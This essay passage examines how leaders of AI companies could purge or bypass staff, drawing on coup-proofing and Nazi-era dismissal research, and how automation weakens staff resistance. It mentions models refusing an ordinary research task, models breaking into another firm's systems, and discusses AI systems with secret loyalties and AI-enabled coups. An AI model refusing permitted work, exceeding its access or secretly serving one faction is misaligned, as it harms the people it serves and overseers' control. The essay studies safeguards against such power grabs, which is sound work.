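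*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a serious outside threat can make an army more loyal, because officers who seize power must then face the threat themselves. Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to a general and his present position is worth 0.3, but he keeps either only if the country's enemy is defeated. A coup would succeed 80% of the time, and attempting one would reduce his payoff by 0.1 whether or not it worked. If he would defeat the enemy 80% of the time, a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54 to him, while loyalty is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If he would defeat the enemy only 10% of the time, a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.02 and loyalty is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so he stays loyal.

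In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler always appoints the ablest general available and, if necessary, gives him fewer troops and weapons. This is because ability costs the ruler nothing, while troops and weapons are expensive and an incompetent general would waste them. McMahon and Slantchev also object that in Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model, competence has nothing to do with the ability to defeat an enemy, which is the main reason to want an able general.

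Coups still happen in the model because generals often know more about the threat than rulers do. A ruler who overestimates the threat makes the army strong enough to overthrow him, while one who underestimates it has a loyal army that is too weak to win.

Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of government, so their officers have little reason to save the ruler. They fight for him only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite. A strong enemy therefore doesn't guarantee loyalty if able people expect to do well under that enemy.

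Paine's argument applies to AI researchers better than McMahon and Slantchev's does, because if their company loses to a competitor, the competitor will probably want to hire them. But some researchers think the competitor's victory would be a disaster for everyone, which gives them more reason to stand by their leaders.

However, AI companies have a close parallel to McMahon and Slantchev's remedy. The access tiers described earlier let a leader keep the best researchers but restrict what they can reach.

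### What German universities and companies lost

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Within about a year, some 15% of university academics had lost their posts. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to measure how much science depends on particular people. He could compare departments because some lost more than half of their scientists and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with how well each would otherwise have done.

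In a 2016 paper, Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from the 1920s to 1980. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ, and the effect was still present in 1980. Allied bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments could rebuild laboratories, but those that had lost outstanding scientists found it harder to attract good successors.

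Students also suffered. In a 2010 study of mathematics departments, Waldinger found that when the quality of professors was one standard deviation higher, students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their doctoral dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

Companies lost people too. Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) studied 655 firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange, many of which forced out Jewish managers after the Nazis came to power. Firms that had employed Jewish managers lost about a fifth of their senior management on average. Their share prices fell by about 10% relative to those of other firms and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Their dividends and returns on assets also fell. The estimated total loss in market value was about 1.8% of Germany's national income. Firms suffered most when they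 lost managers who had degrees or sat on the boards of other companies.

These measurements are unusually good, but they probably overstate how much competence an average loyalty purge would remove. The Nazis dismissed most of these people because of their ancestry, and many were exceptional. The dismissed physicists made up about 15% of their field but had received more than half of its citations. A company that removes its critics would lose less if they were ordinary employees, but it could lose just as much if the people who speak up are the ones with the best job offers elsewhere, as the models of outside options predict.

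### Armies organised to prevent coups

Rulers can also make an army less capable without dismissing anyone. *The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, compares how the armies of North and South Vietnam, and of Iraq and Iran during their war in the 1980s, promoted officers, trained, gave orders and shared information. To make coups harder to organise, rulers who feared them promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training, made commanders wait for orders from above and discouraged units from communicating with one another. These practices also make an army worse at fighting.

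Iraq is a useful case because Saddam Hussein's controls over his military changed during the war with Iran. In February 1986, Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, and Iraqi counterattacks failed to retake it. Saddam then relaxed some of his controls over his best units, mainly the Republican Guard. These units expanded, rehearsed their attacks and based promotions more on competence. In April 1988, they retook al-Faw in less than two days.

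The change in organisation can't explain all of that success, since Iraq also used chemical weapons and Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war. But the same ruler got much better results from the same country's soldiers within about two years. He relaxed the controls once defeat by Iran began to look more dangerous than a coup, much as Shih, Zhang and Liu would expect.

Talmadge's evidence consists of detailed case studies, so it gives no percentage that could be applied elsewhere. It does suggest that a company could do itself similar damage by stopping teams from sharing what they know. For example, a group in a closed building might repeat a failed experiment because nobody is allowed to tell it about the first attempt. The company would then lose research because of its controls, even though it had fired no one.

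### Losing people and frightening the rest

A purge affects output in at least two ways. The company loses the dismissed people's work, and those who remain may work differently. Studies of scientists' sudden deaths help separate these effects, because a death removes a scientist without making colleagues fear for their jobs. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) found that after 112 leading scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower.

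In a 2012 paper, Waldinger found a larger effect in Germany, where losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's productivity by about 13% and a chemist's by about 16.5%. Colleagues who had not written papers with the dismissed scientists did not become less productive. That result doesn't rule out harm from fear. Scientists throughout Germany knew about the dismissals, and because the study compared departments with one another, it would have missed a drop in output that was equal across all of them.

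A field experiment by Matthias Heinz and colleagues (2020) comes closer to measuring how those who stay react. The researchers set up a call centre and hired people for two shifts. Before the second shift, they dismissed about a fifth of the workers in some groups. The remaining workers were 12% less productive than those in comparison groups without dismissals. They had no further shifts to lose, so the drop probably reflects anger at how the employer had treated their colleagues. If they had expected more shifts, fear of dismissal might have made them work harder, as it does in Montagnes and Wolton's model of purges.

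A company of 1,000 equally productive people that dismissed 50 of them would lose 5% of its output directly. If the remaining 950 each did 12% less, as in the call centre, the company would also lose the equivalent of another 114 people's work, more than twice the direct loss. A call centre is a poor guide to a research laboratory, however, and the effect would probably be smaller if staff thought the dismissals were fair.

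Fear may do more damage in research than in routine work, because researchers can protect themselves by avoiding risky subjects and withholding bad news. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent after the US government had investigated many researchers' ties to China. About 42% said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the survey suggests that security investigations can affect far more people than those accused. It is also consistent with the morale effect described earlier, in which US procurement officers did worse work for leaders they disagreed with.

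### What a purge would cost an AI company

A purge would probably do serious damage to an AI company's research. Few people know how to train the most capable models, much of what they know is not written down, and competitors are eager to hire them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

A company that dismisses researchers may help its rivals. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that after Jewish chemists fled from Germany to the United States, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. This was mainly because the refugees attracted new researchers to their fields. Qian Xuesen likewise helped a rival after the United States drove him back to China. An AI researcher can move to a competitor in the same city, although trade secret law limits what they can take with them.

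A company that dismisses the people who run its safety tests becomes less likely to find a dangerous fault, but nobody can see this until something goes wrong. The dismissals may not delay the next model and could even speed it up, so leaders may think a purge does little harm, particularly if they aim it at safety staff. OpenAI continued to release models after it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, but those releases are little evidence of what the team would have discovered.

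A leader also doesn't have to replace the whole workforce. Dessein and Garicano find that leaders are likely to put loyal but less able people in "bottleneck" tasks, where a single departure could ruin the team's chances, although economists would normally expect the most talented people to do them. In an AI company, the equivalent might be the few posts with authority to approve a release or move a model's weights. These jobs require care and technical knowledge, but not necessarily the ability to invent a new training method. By filling them with loyalists, a leader could gain much of the benefit of a purge while keeping the best researchers in other roles.

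Relying on loyal staff would be harder if the order itself needed exceptional skill. Perhaps only a few specialists could change a model so that it secretly favours one person in a way that good testers would miss. The leader would then need a specialist who is also loyal, and might not find one.

### Whether a company in the lead can afford it

Suppose an AI company is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival when a purge slows it to 80% of its usual speed for a year. It ends the year 2.4 months behind where it would have been. If the rival hires some of the dismissed staff and works 5% faster that year, the rival gains another 0.6 months. The lead shrinks from 12 months to 9. A company that started only two months ahead would end the year a month behind.

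So a company with a large lead can better withstand the loss of competence from a purge, but it may also have less need for one. In Dessein and Garicano's model, evenly matched teams are the most likely to choose loyalists, because able people leave when an even contest turns against them. An engineer who would leave if the company's chance of winning fell below one in three is safe to hire when that chance is 80%, since bad news might cut it only to 55%. A team that is far behind also hires able people, because it can win only if everything goes well.

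The answer changes if the leader fears a challenge from inside. *Loyalty in Tournaments* (Dessein and Garicano, 2023), an earlier version of the work, models a leader who has to defeat both a subordinate and an outside competitor. If the leader is far enough ahead of the competitor, the subordinate is the greater danger, so the leader hires someone less able. When the competitor is close, the leader may need a strong subordinate to win.

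Staff who refuse an order resemble the inside challenger more than the engineer who leaves, because they stay and obstruct the leader's plans. A chief executive whose company is far ahead has less to fear from competitors, can lose some talent without losing the lead, and may see the staff as the main remaining obstacle. A board therefore has reason to look more closely at dismissals and changes in staff access as the company's lead grows.

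A purge is most harmful to a leader in a close race, but it may also be less necessary, because staff who dread a rival's victory may accept orders they would otherwise refuse. That gives leaders a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, but a chief executive may know more about competitors than most of the staff do. Employees told to skip a safety test because a rival is about to overtake the company can reasonably ask for evidence.

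## How AI systems that do the work reduce the need for willing staff

A leader could lose much less by choosing staff for loyalty or dismissing critics if AI systems do the work of engineers and researchers. Where these systems replace jobs, the leader also has fewer staff to persuade, screen or dismiss.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their force if AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers as well as people do and obeyed whoever controlled it. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The systems of early 2025 were far less capable.

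On AXRP, Davidson described a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the country returned to more democratic government. The soldiers could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation. With capable enough AI, they might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

A leader could also replace his supporters with AI. La Boétie's tyrant had to keep rewarding the people who helped him, but a chief executive no longer needs his loyal engineers once they have automated the company. Even loyal staff therefore have a selfish reason to want humans to stay in important posts.

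Companies also have ordinary reasons to automate. AI can be faster and cheaper than staff, and if fewer people can access a model's weights, a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to recruit. But AI workers can be an insider threat too, as OpenAI found when two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly puts the orders of one person or a small group ahead of everything else, including the law. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains the AI that replaces its senior engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. If told to, such a system would skip a safety test that no law required.

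An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its organisation or the public but really works for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, because they have the most control over how their companies build models. Employees cannot refuse to take part in something they don't know about, and the danger grows if AI has already replaced the developers who might have noticed it.

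Exclusive access means only a few people can use AI much more capable than anyone else's. It is an extreme form of the access tiers companies already have. A chief executive could get excellent advice on how to outmanoeuvre the board, while the directors had only a weaker model to help them respond.

### Able or loyal, once AI helps both

In the simple calculation from the previous section, a leader multiplied each candidate's competence by their chance of staying loyal, and the more competent candidate scored slightly higher. Suppose AI helps both candidates, but the less competent one more.

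| | Able candidate | Loyal candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying loyal | 70% | 95% |
| Output without AI | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Value to the leader without AI | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Output with AI | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Value to the leader with AI | 0.665 | 0.855 |

With AI, the loyal candidate is a much better choice for the leader. The leader would choose the able candidate only if that person had more than a 90% chance of staying loyal, compared with 63% without AI.

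The result depends on AI narrowing the gap between the candidates. If AI doubled both candidates' output instead, the able one would still win, by 1.26 to 1.14. AI could even widen the gap if it did the easy work and left the hardest to people. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who can edit code, write the hardest 10% or supervise AI models. While that remains true, a leader who hires mediocre loyalists will still get less done.

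### Fewer people to screen

Automation also makes loyalty tests more useful to leaders, even if the tests don't improve. Like restricted access, automation reduces the number of people who have to agree. Suppose AI does so much of the work that leaders need only five people to disable a safety test. If they choose those five from the 712 of 1,000 employees who passed the imperfect loyalty test in the earlier example, there is about a 75% chance that none would refuse.

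The leaders could then test those 712 people again. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's errors, about 572 people would pass both, including eight who would refuse. The chance that a team of five drawn from this group had no refusers would rise to 93%. In practice the errors would probably be related, so the second test would help less.

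Together the two tests would reject about 236 people who would have obeyed. A company that needed everyone's work could not do without them, but leaders who need only five people would lose very little.

A small workforce also makes it harder for refusal to spread. Someone who will refuse only after 15 colleagues have done so will never refuse in a company of ten.

### How much of the work AI already does

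AI now writes most of the code at several leading companies. At Anthropic, Claude's share rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that this share was over 90% by September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), with engineers approving the code.

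The amount of code has grown even faster. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. The company did not necessarily get 45 times as much done, and The Decoder called the real gain in productivity unclear even at the eightfold figure.

Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

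Good researchers are valuable partly because they know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can do this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the paper compared the models with the best human attempt.

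The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match their results in about 43% of the computing time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

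Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models and picked tasks with quick, clear scores. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a truly new idea, but none of the human experts' solutions did either. So AI can already replace some of the judgment of skilled researchers, but the study does not show that it can decide what a laboratory should work on.

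Outsiders have trouble checking how far automation has gone inside a company. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

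### Where companies still need people

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much power staff have lost. Suppose releasing a model takes ten steps and AI does nine of them. The people responsible for the tenth can still block the release by refusing to do it. Staff could therefore keep much of their power until AI takes over the last step, and then lose it suddenly.

Code review is one step that can still depend on staff. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that the firms' output rose by less. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often. Reviewers who can hold up the whole company have more leverage than programmers whose work AI has taken over.

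Companies also need people to keep AI agents secure, but perhaps not many. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. KSL reports that the company screened every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions that month. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions, which about 22 full-time staff could examine at ten minutes each. Whoever decides what the screening blocks would have more influence than those 22 people, since nobody could read a billion decisions.

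In data centres, technicians replace broken equipment and guards control the doors. AI companies rent much of their computing power from other firms, so their leaders cannot choose or dismiss many of these workers. But a technician who replaces a faulty chip cannot tell when a model running on it is about to help with something illegal.

Lawyers and company officers approve contracts and official filings, partly so that courts can hold someone responsible. They can delay an unlawful plan by refusing to sign. But a chief executive may need only one willing signatory and can often choose who that is. Approval from a regulator or an independent board is harder to get around.

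People are also still better at evaluating results. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. A company that relied on such a model to run its safety tests could mistake a lucky result for evidence that a system is safe.

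If these jobs are the last that people do, leaders will find it unusually hard to ignore the people who hold them. But there will be few such people, so leaders can select them carefully, and AI may eventually do their work too.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

Replacing staff with AI might not remove resistance, because the AI might refuse too. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse if anyone asks it to help seize power illegitimately. Forethought recommends that all developers train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or give other models secret loyalties. In some ways, such a model would be a better check than an employee, because it has no mortgage or visa that depends on the job and doesn't need many colleagues to refuse first.

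Copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision. If ten engineers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an order, there is an 89% chance that at least one will refuse. If ten copies of a model always decide alike, and the model has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is only 20%. This uniformity would help if developers could make the model refuse reliably, because every copy would then refuse.

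A leader may also be able to change the model. AI companies routinely retrain models and keep versions with few safeguards for internal use. A model's refusal protects the public only if the leader cannot switch to a version that will obey.

Many harmful orders are legal, and a model trained only to obey the law would carry them out. Broader ethical limits might prevent this, but models with such limits can also refuse harmless work. For example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, although all eight were meant to represent ordinary AI research. The case for loosening the limits grows stronger as such refusals become more common. Elected governments can also reasonably object to a company's model having a veto over lawful policy.

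AI systems can't always prevent a coup by staying out of it. Davidson argued on AXRP that one could succeed if 10% of AI systems secretly supported it and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

### Whether outsiders could still stop a leader

A chief executive with no human staff would still depend on electricity, customers, banks and the courts. Replacing engineers with AI would not by itself enable a company to stop the police. Forethought's most extreme scenarios therefore also require either that AI has replaced many soldiers or officials, or that one company is so far ahead that it can hack military or government systems or build its own weapons.

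Outsiders can act only on what they know about an AI company, and they often learn it from employees. In 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar pointed out that companies did not have to tell the public how capable their internal models were. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The companies write those summaries themselves, so someone still has to check them.

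### Which safeguards would outlast the staff

Forethought proposes setting rules on what AI may help with, enforcing them with technical measures, and sharing information and access among several parties. The table compares versions of these safeguards by whether they would still restrain a leader after AI had replaced most of the staff.

| Safeguard | Whose cooperation it needs | Likely strength once most staff are gone |
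|---|---|---|
| Company rules on what its AI may do | Staff who train and test models | Weak, because leaders can change the rules |
| The same rules in laws or contracts | Regulators, courts and customers | Stronger, if they can verify which model is in use |
| Several people must approve sensitive actions | Staff with authority to approve | Weak, if leaders choose the few who remain |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who know about the problem | Weak, because few people are left to report it |
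| Outside audits | Independent auditors | Strong, if leaders cannot end or restrict their access |
| Access to capable AI shared among several parties | Legislators, auditors and other companies | Strong, because these people never worked for the leader |

Contracts are probably the easiest way to put rules beyond one leader's control. An AI company can restrict how a government customer uses its model, and the government can demand safeguards in return. Neither can then change the terms alone. But a government can switch to another supplier, as President Trump threatened to do in the June 2026 memorandum.

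Davidson and his co-authors want independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, with access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered the model. This check would still work with very few staff if some of those places were outside the company, but it would not reveal a problem that existed before the company took the fingerprint.

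Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would matter more as staff numbers fall, but they would have fewer employees to guide them. They would need capable AI of their own and the right to report problems without the company redacting their reports.

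Sharing access to AI does the most to prevent one person from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but it could also give more people dangerous tools. Forethought therefore recommends that companies share AI that is good at strategy widely, but give AI that is good at hacking first to the people who defend important systems. It recommends that several government bodies oversee AI that can design weapons, without sharing it widely. Access also needs to come quickly, because a rival or regulator that gets it six months late may be too far behind to check anything.

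Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because other powerful people would object to losing their own protection. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how many leaders fit that description.

They also recommend that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. A company could do this by giving staff seats on its board or a vote on dangerous projects. A leader who no longer needs the staff's work will have little reason to respect those rights unless a court or regulator can enforce them. Employees are more likely to win enforceable rights and outside audits while they can still stop the company by refusing to work.
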